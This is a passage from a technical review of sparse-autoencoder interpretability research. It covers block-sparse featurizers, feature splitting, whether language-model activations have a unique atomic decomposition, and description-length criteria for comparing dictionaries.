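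The three featurizers averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 achievable with the true subspaces. A TopK SAE averaged about 0.53. The measure used only as many SAE latents as the feature had dimensions. The SAE's low score therefore shows that no small set of latents contained the whole feature, but the full SAE may still have reconstructed the vectors well.

The comparison included MFA, which also uses multidimensional units but assigns each vector to one region instead of adding contributions from several units. MFA scored 0.38, but the score rose to 0.88 when Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces it had learned and added their contributions. Most of its failure therefore came from assigning each vector to a single region when the vector was a sum of several contributions.

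These results favor blocks, but the test data came from the process the featurizers assume. Features were independent and equally common, each sample contained exactly four, and there was no noise. The test shows that block-sparse featurizers can recover a sum of manifolds when there is one, but not whether activations in real networks have that structure.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) repeated the experiment with similar data and the Grassmannian version. To make the comparison fairer to the SAE, it regrouped the SAE's latents after training. It also added a second dataset in which some features tended to occur together. The table shows the average $R^2$.

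| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no regrouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, regrouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When features were independent, the better regrouping method reduced the advantage of blocks from 0.41 to 0.12. Blocks had a clearer advantage when features were correlated, because regrouping relies on which latents are active together and can merge concepts that merely co-occur. The featurizer's 0.77 is well below the scores that Fel and colleagues reported, but they used the best settings from a search, which may explain some of the difference.

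Jerpelea and Ananthram found that block-sparse featurizers still split features, usually between two blocks that cover nearly perpendicular parts of the same manifold. Across ten training runs with different random starts, every feature was in a single block at least once, but some were split in other runs. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting. Raising the budget from four blocks to eight increased it until every feature was split. So the random start and the budget can still determine whether a concept appears as one unit or two.

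A rule called Tournament Top-K reduced the splitting. When two high-ranking blocks overlap, it keeps only one, so the remaining block has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature. On the correlated data, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 77% to 90%. Here again, changing the selection rule changed which units the dictionary contains, even though the block structure stayed the same.

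These featurizers add the assumption that all blocks have the same number of latents, though the features span one to three dimensions. Jerpelea and Ananthram found three-dimensional blocks that had absorbed up to three unrelated straight-line features. They then tried mixing block sizes, which failed under every selection rule they tested. Plain TopK selected large blocks too often because their lists of scores were longer. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size made it select small blocks too often. A penalty on block size and a JumpReLU version also failed.

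A fixed block size therefore brings back the assumption of equal dimensions that Hindupur and colleagues criticized in TopK.

### Blocks in image models

Fel and colleagues tested their featurizers mainly on image models. On activations from DINOv3, a large image model, they compared descriptions by how many bits each needed to transmit an activation vector to a given accuracy. The total covers the labels of the active blocks, their activations, the remaining error and a share of the bits needed for the dictionary.

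Specifying which blocks are active can take far fewer bits than specifying each active latent. Naming 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If each block has three latents, naming the same 48 latents individually out of 12,288 takes about 449 bits.

The Grassmannian version gave shorter descriptions than one-direction blocks for every dictionary size and budget tested, at an accuracy that preserved DINOv3's image classification performance. The best block size was between two and four. But this comparison held the number of blocks and the number of active blocks constant, so the labels were the same length at every block size. The descriptions were shorter because the larger blocks left less error to describe, which saved more than the extra activations added.

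The best block size also depended on the featurizer. For the Vanilla version it was between one and three, so single directions did best in some settings. The Group Lasso version tolerated larger blocks. Fel and colleagues trust the general trend more than any particular number because the differences near the best size were small. These results leave open whether description length is a neutral standard.

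They also measured how many of its dimensions a block uses. Their main measure, the stable rank, is 1 if a block varies along a single direction and $b$ if it varies equally along all $b$. The stable rank leveled off between two and four, even when blocks had 16 latents, so they conclude that DINOv3's concepts typically have two to four dimensions. They also report the effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions. By that measure, 16-latent blocks in the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions used about 10 dimensions. The typical concept therefore has a few strong dimensions, and the total depends on how one counts the weak ones.

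The most detailed case is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Each of these neurons responds to curves at a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents fill most of the gaps between the neurons' ranges, but each latent also responds to only a narrow range. Fel and colleagues found one block of 16 latents that was active at every orientation.

When Fel and colleagues rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. Most of the loop's variance came from three components, which circled once (59%), twice (18%) and three times (12%) per rotation. The second may explain an older finding that some curve neurons respond identically when a curve turns by 180 degrees. To check that the method had not created the second and third components, they passed the first component plus random noise through the block. The second and third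 then accounted for only about 0.04% each.

This is good evidence that the family has a shared, continuous structure. Curves exist at every angle, so the points between two neurons' preferred orientations have a clear meaning. Fel and colleagues go further and call the many separate SAE latents an artifact of the featurizer rather than a property of the network. But the network's own neurons are also separate detectors for separate orientations, even though one block describes more compactly what they have in common.

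They also found blocks in DINOv3 that tracked, across twelve rendered objects, the amount of light on each object and the size of its shadow. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that control robots. It reports features for perception, the robot's own position and progress through a task.

Splitting remains a problem in real models. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, and had to remove several blocks at once to see a clear effect on most of the features they studied.

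In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) used human labels to try to prevent splitting. They used outlines of objects in photographs to set the starting directions of some blocks, then trained selected blocks to respond to particular objects. In a test with 75 blocks and 75 object categories, AI reviewers compared pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block. They found a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs, compared with 59.9% for the unguided Vanilla version. Guidance made reconstruction worse, lowering explained variance from 80.4% to 76.9% in a larger comparison with 4,096 blocks.

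Some of the benefit extended to objects outside the training labels. When Chang and Krutsylo withheld about half the categories, the best single block for a withheld category detected it in 66% of the images that contained it, compared with 57% without guidance, with similar false-alarm rates. But the labels determine part of the list of concepts in advance, so a dictionary trained to find baseball gloves can't show that the model itself treats baseball gloves as one concept.

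### Do blocks suit language models?

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be the wrong prior for language, much as single directions are wrong for a sum of manifolds. An earlier attempt also gives reason for doubt. One of the discoverers of the weekday circle later worked with two others on SAEs designed to learn such features directly. They divided the latents into equal groups and penalized the sum of the groups' lengths, as in Group Lasso.

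The first experiment used artificial data with 1,600 circles in a 200-dimensional space. Four non-negative latents per circle would have been enough, but ordinary SAEs learned more, and doubling the total number of latents roughly doubled the number per circle. With groups of two, both latents in a group initially learned the same direction. An extra penalty fixed this, but several groups still shared each circle.

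On GPT-2, the grouped SAEs reconstructed activations slightly better than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity, and the latents in a group often had related meanings, but the weekday and month circles were still spread over many latents. Of the 25 latents most active on months, only about half shared a group with another of the 25. A TopK version worked badly. It was also unclear whether a group of related latents was one multidimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional ones. Unlike these SAEs, the later featurizers allow negative activations, so this failure is a reason for caution about them but doesn't show that they fail too.

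Even the weekday circle may be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's representation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next, which suggested that the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved the representation of a weekday around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect on later layers and on the model's predictions. Steps near a day had little effect compared with steps between days, which suggests seven separate states.

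Gupta and colleagues looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between the days on the circle. In Llama, clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. They then tested sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's representation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. The prediction changed by more than an hour when they moved the representation equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane, which they took from the difference between early and late times.

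Sentences that left the day uncertain did not fill the gaps between days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation moved towards the center of the circle as the two days became equally likely. It mostly stayed on the line for one of the two days rather than moving along the rim to a point between them.

This result complicates the case against one-direction latents. If each day is a separate state and its distance from the center reflects certainty, one latent per day with a variable activation describes the weekdays quite well. Group-max, which treats the days as mutually exclusive, also fits, except that it would keep one day active in texts that mention none. A block would represent the same seven states and their order, but it would add a continuum between them that the model doesn't appear to use.

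Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are insensitive to small changes. Weekdays are also discrete in ordinary language, so the weekday result may not carry over to concepts with meaningful intermediate values, such as color or temperature. Gupta and colleagues have not yet run the same tests on such concepts.

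## Is there one true decomposition to find?

A claim about a model's ontology assumes that the model has one set of concepts for a dictionary to match. If so, disagreements between TopK and L1 dictionaries are errors that a better method could correct; otherwise, the dictionaries may be different descriptions of the same activity. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that SAEs can find such a set. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that, under certain assumptions, only one efficient decomposition exists, and test predictions that follow from those assumptions.

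### What changes when the dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues found that latents depend on dictionary size. One of their dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary had three in its place, one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes text. Researchers call this feature splitting. If latents keep splitting as dictionaries grow, there may be no size at which they match the model's own concepts.

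Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test completeness, they developed SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, they call it a novel latent, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call these reconstruction latents, and use them to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding them.

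The experiments used eight GPT-2 dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Adding novel latents and swapping the others gradually converted a GPT-2 dictionary with 768 latents into one with 12,288. On average, both kinds of step improved reconstruction. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, missing some information altogether rather than just describing it more coarsely.

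Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that latents combine as well as split. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one latent to describe the square. Like the dog and poodle compound, the "blue square" latent makes the code sparser without adding information.

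To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. In the version they describe in most detail, the original SAE had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304, about four of which were active for each direction. The meta-SAE decomposed the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

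This is good evidence that the large dictionary contained compounds, but weaker evidence about GPT-2 itself. The parts that the meta-SAE found explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity mechanism, BatchTopK, so those parts may not be basic either. The original SAE used an L1 penalty, according to *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. An L1 penalty favors compounds, so it may be the reason the Einstein latent is a compound. Leask and colleagues also attribute the compounds to the sparsity penalty, and they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

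### The case for unique features

Peng and colleagues make the linear representation hypothesis exact. They postulate that every vector $x$ the model produces is a sum

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j\, g_j, \qquad f_j \geq 0,$$

in which at most $K$ of the $M$ strengths $f_j$ are nonzero. They call these features atomic. The directions $g_j$ have length one and must be well separated, which means that for some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

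$$\Big\lVert \sum_j v_j\, g_j \Big\rVert \geq \gamma\, \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

This condition ensures that no two different codes with at most $K$ nonzero entries produce the same vector. If two did, their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and would produce the zero vector. The inequality implies that such a difference is zero, so the two codes would be the same. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another violate the condition if $K$ is 2 or more, because they sum to zero.

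The remaining condition, richness, requires features to occur in varied combinations. For any $K$ features, their strengths on the inputs where no other feature is active must not fit into finitely many subspaces of dimension lower than $K$. For $K = 2$, "French" and "legal" must occur together in many different proportions, because all vectors with the same proportion lie on one line.

Suppose a rival dictionary has $m$ latents, with at most $k$ active on any input. It rebuilds every vector exactly, and its directions are equally well separated. Peng and colleagues prove that if $m = M$ and $k = K$, the rival is the true dictionary with its latents in a different order. No rival of any size can have $k < K$. A rival with fewer than $M$ latents must have $k \geq 2K$, so using even one fewer latent at least doubles the maximum number active on any input. They proved restricted versions of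 the theorems themselves, used AI to prove the final ones, and checked the results in the proof-checking language Lean.

The case $K = 2$ shows why the true dictionary is unique. The directions for "French" and "legal" span a plane, and by richness, the vectors in that plane do not fit on finitely many lines. A rival dictionary with $k = 2$ also has one plane for each pair of latents. Any rival plane that differs from the French-legal plane meets it in at most a line, so finitely many such planes could not contain all the vectors. One rival plane must therefore be the French-legal plane, and by the same argument, another must be the French-poetry plane. These two planes share only the "French" line. Because the rival's directions are well separated, two of its planes can share a line only if they share a latent. The shared latent lies in both planes, so it must point along "French".

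To check whether a rival could have fewer latents than there are features, Peng and colleagues link each feature to the latents the rival needs to express that feature's direction. If $k < 2K$, they can pair every feature with a different latent, so the rival must have at least as many latents as there are features.

The colored-shapes example violates the theorem's richness condition, so its nine-latent dictionary does not contradict the theorem. If every color and shape has strength 1 when present, a blue square always contains "blue" and "square" in the same proportion, and one latent can represent both. A single "blue square" latent cannot rebuild the vectors exactly if that proportion varies. So whether compounds can replace the true features without error depends partly on how freely the strengths vary.

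Richness also requires inputs that are both red and blue, which the example doesn't contain. Many real concepts exclude each other in the same way. No one could check the condition directly either, because there are about $10^{439}$ ways to choose 128 features from 131,072.

### Recovery by dictionaries that are too small

The uniqueness theorem applies only to exact reconstruction, but real dictionaries make errors and are probably too small. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let $p_j$ be the share of inputs on which feature $j$ is active, and number the features from most to least common. The total frequency of the features that do not fit into a dictionary with $m$ latents is

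$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j.$$

If the dictionary allows $K$ active latents and its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it contains a close match for every feature with $p_j \geq C\, T(m)$, where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The result requires that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that feature strengths vary continuously. It does not require every combination of features to occur.

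Peng and colleagues compare choosing a decomposition to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, they would need that word plus a second word for "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient if the two ever occur apart.

The guarantee is weak. If feature frequencies fall as $1/j^2$, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows like $\sqrt{m}$, where $m is the dictionary size, so the guarantee for a dictionary 100 times larger covers only about 10 times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

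Three predictions follow. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Large dictionaries should contain general features as well as their special cases, even if the general ones disappear at intermediate sizes.

The last prediction needs a separate theorem, because a special case never occurs without the general feature. For a parent feature such as "dog" and a child such as "poodle", the data don't determine the directions uniquely. For any $\lambda \geq 0$,

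$$f_1 g_1 + f_2 g_2 = (f_1 + \lambda f_2)\, g_1 + f_2\, (g_2 - \lambda g_1).$$

Both sides have the same number of active latents, and they are active on the same inputs, so the theorem guarantees only that some latent is active when the parent is present and another is active when the child is present.

In full absorption, $\lambda = -1$ and the parent latent's activation is $f_1 - f_2$. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, which would make the activation negative. The two strengths were always equal in the earlier example, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

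### Tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which search systems use to find similar texts. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on embeddings of about 90 million texts. All the SAEs used ordinary TopK, with $k$ increasing from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew.

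In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 60% and 66%. Latents that were active more often were more likely to persist in the medium-sized and large dictionaries, as the theory predicts.

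They also retrained some SAEs from a different random start and others with $k = 128$. For Gemini, the share of latents with a match was as follows:

| Latents and original $k$ | Same size and $k$, new random start | Same size, $k = 128$ | All larger dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512, $k = 32$ | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% |
| 4,096, $k = 32$ | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768, $k = 64$ | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% |

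In the dictionary with 32,768 latents, almost as many latents had matches in both larger dictionaries as in a retrained copy. Enlarging the dictionary therefore changed it little more than retraining it from a new random start did. But only about half the latents reappeared in the retrained copy, which adds to the evidence of instability that Paulo and Belrose found in language models.

The table also shows that, at 4,096 latents, 87% of latents reappeared after a new random start, but only 72% did after $k$ was raised from 32 to 128. The sparsity budget thus affected which latents the SAE learned, although each figure comes from a single pair of dictionaries. Peng and colleagues did not compare TopK with any other sparsity mechanism.

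The test of the second prediction used SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. Principal components matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. Some collections overlapped, so some of these comparisons involved shared data. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, since they depend on the variance of the whole dataset and must be perpendicular. Another method that learns an overcomplete dictionary would be a harder baseline.

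The third test used labeled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species. At every level, single latents identified the categories best, on average, in the two largest dictionaries. Peng and colleagues also found general latents that disappeared and then returned as dictionary size increased. In the smallest dictionary, the best Gemini latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of words starting with "ab". The figure was 24% with 2,048 latents and 95% with 131,072.

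This dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same $k$ as the largest ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from setting $k$ too low, which fits other evidence that a wrong L0 distorts features. An analyst who used a dictionary with 2,048 latents and a small $k$ could therefore wrongly conclude that the model has no general category for words starting with "a".

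### What the tests leave open

The uniqueness theorem assumes that representations are exact sparse sums and doesn't prove it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that one could even treat such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. The three confirmed predictions give the hypothesis some support, but other explanations are possible. Common topics in text might produce similar latents at many dictionary sizes even if the model had no atomic features. Frequently active latents also receive more training, which could make them more repeatable. Training the same SAEs on embeddings from an untrained model would help separate the structure of the text from what the model has learned.

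Persistence was also much lower in the real embeddings than in simulations that satisfy most of the theory's assumptions. In simulated data with independent features and the correct $k$, 94–96% of latents persisted by activation at a threshold of 0.8. In the real embeddings, 60% and 66% of latents persisted in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, even at a looser threshold of 0.7. The gap could be due to incorrect values of $k$ or to embeddings that are only partly sparse sums of features.

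If the postulate is true, different mechanisms should also find the same common features whenever each has a suitable sparsity level and reconstructs well.

Breaking latents into parts cannot show which dictionary is basic. Peng and colleagues use the largest dictionary as a stand-in for the true features and describe the latents of smaller ones as mixtures, or "molecules". One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, while the largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. Leask and colleagues instead broke latents from a large dictionary into units that resembled the latents of a small one. An overcomplete dictionary can usually express any direction given enough terms (the "transform" latent took 17 terms), so each group found mixtures in the dictionary it had not chosen as basic.

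Leask and colleagues also studied a different kind of vector, using token-level activations from language models where Peng and colleagues used text embeddings. Token-level activations must support further computation, and they also carry dense information such as position in the text. A text embedding is a final summary, and search systems usually compare embeddings by a simple measure such as cosine similarity. This use may encourage a more linear arrangement than in the middle of a language model. Peng and colleagues suggest testing token-level activations next.

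Existing evidence gives some reason to expect a worse fit there. If token activations were exact sparse sums, a large enough dictionary with enough active latents should leave almost no error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied JumpReLU SAEs on two Gemma 2 models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They set aside the part of the error that a linear function of the activation vector can predict, because that part may contain features the SAE has not yet learned. In the middle layers, the remaining error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at fixed L0. It shrank when more latents could be active, so tight sparsity may be partly responsible. Searching for better latent activations on each input reduced it only slightly, so a weak encoder explains little of it.

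### When two features always occur together

Uniqueness also fails when two features always occur together. Suppose their directions are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0, 1)$, and their strengths vary independently between 0 and 1. Two latents along the true directions can reconstruct every vector using only positive activations, and so can two latents along $(1, -0.2)$ and $(-0.2, 1)$. Both dictionaries have two active latents and no reconstruction error, so TopK with $k = 2$ gives them the same loss.

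A weak L1 penalty does distinguish them. Total activation is lowest for the narrowest pair of directions that still encloses all the vectors, which here is the true pair. But if neither feature were ever more than twice as strong as the other, the narrowest pair would be $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, so the penalty would favor two compounds. If the strengths were always equal, a single latent along $(1, 1)$ would be enough, and none of the common mechanisms would favor separating the features.

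Here the data fit several decompositions, and the sparsity mechanism can determine which one the analyst sees. The features could still be distinct for the model if later layers use them differently, but the activation vectors used to train an SAE don't include that evidence. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem for a different setting, in which an algorithm can choose inputs and observe a function's responses. Under suitable conditions, this identifies the underlying directions even when they outnumber the dimensions.

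### Other guarantees and what they require

Mathematicians studied when dictionaries are unique long before SAEs existed. One standard measure is a dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no vector has two different codes with at most $k$ active latents. The three directions at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, so only codes with one active latent are certain to be unique.

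*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error must have a spark greater than $2k$, which makes its features unique up to order and scale, but SAEs trained on real models always leave some error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions. The simple encoders in SAEs may also be too weak to find the codes that the classical theorems describe.

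Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a training algorithm called bias adaptation recovers all the features if activation vectors are sparse, non-negative mixtures of features and some further conditions hold. The algorithm adjusts each latent's offset during training so that the latent is active rarely, without becoming permanently inactive. The proof covers a simplified version of the algorithm, and the version they use on language models also divides latents into groups. In their own comparison, that version combines the consistency of L1-trained SAEs with TopK's better balance between sparsity and reconstruction.

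In the theoretical model in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs fully recover the true features if those features are extremely sparse and do not overlap. When the features are less sparse, some shrink or vanish from the SAE's solution.

| Guarantee | What the activations must be like | What the autoencoder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness theorem | exact sparse sums in rich combinations | rebuild every vector exactly with an efficient dictionary |
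| Recovery principle | exact sparse sums with varying strengths, no two features inseparable | allow $K$ active latents and come close to the lowest possible error |
| Zero-error TopK | exactly reconstructible with $k$ latents | use TopK and leave no error |
| Bias adaptation | sparse, non-negative mixtures from a specified model | adjust each latent's offset to control how often it is active |
| Recovery at extreme sparsity | extremely sparse features that do not overlap | reach the best solution of its training loss |

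These guarantees don't show that any common mechanism recovers the features of a real language model. Shi and colleagues point out that applying such a theorem requires either evidence that its assumptions hold or a proof that small violations do little harm. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) instead studies what the best dictionary must look like even when the data are not sparse sums. Dictionary learning can have a well-defined best solution for such data too, so finding one does not show that the model is built from sparse features.

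### Atomic for what purpose?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, suggest a position between the two. They call a unit atomic if an explanation assigns influence to it without dividing it further, so what counts as atomic depends on the level of detail the analyst chooses. An Einstein latent might be a suitable unit for explaining an answer about the history of physics, but not how a model spells the name. Zhang and Wang still want one latent per concept and one concept per latent, but only for a set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

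Making the code sparser does not reliably produce finer units. Zhang and Wang measured dominance, a latent's share of an input's total activation. Sparser SAEs had higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary size for GPT-2. This is partly arithmetic, since each active latent has a larger average share when fewer are active. But the most dominant latents were also less interpretable and more redundant, which one would not expect if greater sparsity were isolating the model's basic concepts.

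Zhang and Wang's definition removes the need for a single canonical dictionary, but it weakens the ontology claim. If "Einstein" is one concept at one level of detail and several at another, the number of concepts in a dictionary depends on the level of detail as well as the model. There could still be facts about the model alone, such as which distinctions its later layers use, but an analyst would have to establish them separately from the choice of units.

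## What would count as a mechanism-neutral decomposition?

People who ask for a neutral decomposition may want any of three things. An assumption-free decomposition would follow from the activations alone. An invariant one would rest on assumptions but stay the same whichever sparsity mechanism the researcher used, such as TopK or an L1 penalty. An accountable one might change with the mechanism, but the researcher would state what the mechanism assumes and test those assumptions against alternatives.

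### Why some assumptions are unavoidable

A result from image research counts against the assumption-free version. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape and position, without labels. Suppose there are at least two factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$, all independent, with a joint probability density. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ leave the distribution of the factors unchanged even though

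$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

Each new factor $f_i(z)$ thus depends on all the old ones. If one process generates the images from $z$, another process can generate the same images from $f(z)$. An algorithm given only the images can't determine which process produced them. A description that separates the factors of one process mixes the factors of the other.

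The simplest case is two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which are also independent Gaussians with the same variance. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones, but for those $f$ has to be more complicated than a rotation.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to sparse dictionaries. It allows any data-generating process, including a nonlinear one that can absorb a complicated $f$, whereas an SAE's decoder can only add up directions. A sparse feature also has no probability density, because it is exactly zero on most inputs. Suppose two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs. After the 45-degree rotation, both new coordinates are nonzero whenever either feature is active, apart from exact cancellations, so each is active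 on about 2% of inputs. A preference for sparsity therefore picks out the original axes, which it could not do for the Gaussians. Locatello and colleagues contrast their result with the classical result that independent non-Gaussian sources can be recovered from linear mixtures.

But linearity and sparsity are assumptions, and the uniqueness theorem for sparse features depends on both. Locatello and colleagues distinguish assumptions that restrict the method, so that it settles on a particular solution, from assumptions that restrict the data, so that this solution is the true one. A sparsity mechanism restricts only the method, so no choice of mechanism can make a language model's activations sparse sums of features if they are not.

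Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Training many dictionaries and choosing the one with the best loss may therefore not find the right one.

### Agreement between mechanisms

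Even without an assumption-free decomposition, researchers can check which latents reappear when the sparsity mechanism changes. The argument is that methods with different biases should make different mistakes, so a result they share is less likely to be a mistake. The strength of this evidence depends on which mechanisms are compared. Switching from TopK to BatchTopK is an easy test, because the two differ only in how they distribute the same budget of active latents. Switching to signed latents or to blocks is a much harder test.

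The main objection to this standard is that mechanisms can agree because they share an assumption. Sun and colleagues found pairs of nearly opposite latents with both TopK and JumpReLU, so the standard would count each pair as two well-confirmed concepts. But both mechanisms require non-negative activations, which may have split one quantity in two. Adding more mechanisms with the same requirement would make the evidence look stronger without testing whether the requirement caused the split.

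Requiring agreement can also be too strict. A rule that keeps only shared latents would discard Paulo and Belrose's latent for country names in court citations, although a rare concept might fail to reappear only because a dictionary has no room for all the rare concepts at once. Agreement is therefore better for ranking candidates than for producing a complete list. Gerasimov and colleagues' method of pooling the latents that recur across TopK runs could be extended to several mechanisms to rank latents this way.

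A weaker form of agreement requires only that dictionaries share subspaces and leaves the choice of axes within them to the analyst. But a subspace can be stable across mechanisms without identifying a concept. Every dictionary that reconstructs well spans nearly the whole activation space, which is the same for every mechanism. Even with a plane that contains the directions for "French" and "legal", researchers need further evidence to tell whether the model represents those two variables, two mixtures of them, or a single two-dimensional concept.

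### The shortest description

Description length, which Fel and colleagues used to compare block sizes, can also compare decompositions that disagree. The idea comes from Occam's razor. To send an activation vector to someone who already has the decoder, the sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a rough upper bound for an SAE with $D$ latents:

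$$\text{bits per vector} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each activation and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to name a latent. For a public GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and $B = 7$, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly, at the same precision, takes 5,376.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Each text would activate only one latent, but identifying it would take about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a total of 13,993 bits, which appears to come from multiplying the two terms in the bracket. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and it reconstructs only 93% of the variance while the other two descriptions are exact. The formula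 also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which would be an astronomical number for the dictionary of all texts.

The strongest argument for description length is that it penalizes codes that are too sparse as well as codes that are too dense, while a preference for low L0 alone always favors the dictionary of memorized inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that occur in several digits. Sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

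Description length can also reject needless compounds. Suppose two unrelated features are each present on 10% of inputs, either on or off. A dictionary with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.20. Adding a third latent for "both at once" lowers L0 to 0.19, so an L0 penalty favors it. If the sender encodes each latent separately, a latent that is active with probability $p$ costs

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

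bits per input. The two-latent dictionary then needs 0.938 bits and the three-latent one 0.954, so the shorter description is the one without the compound.

This standard has a weakness when the features are related. Suppose 20% of inputs mention a dog and half of those mention a poodle. One dictionary has latents for "dog" and "poodle", and the other has the compound from the earlier example, with latents for "poodle" and "dog other than a poodle".

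| Dictionary | How the sender encodes it | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| dog, poodle | each latent separately | 1.19 |
| poodle, other dog | each latent separately | 0.94 |
| dog, poodle | "dog" first, then "poodle" only if there is a dog | 0.92 |
| poodle, other dog | whether either is active, then which one | 0.92 |

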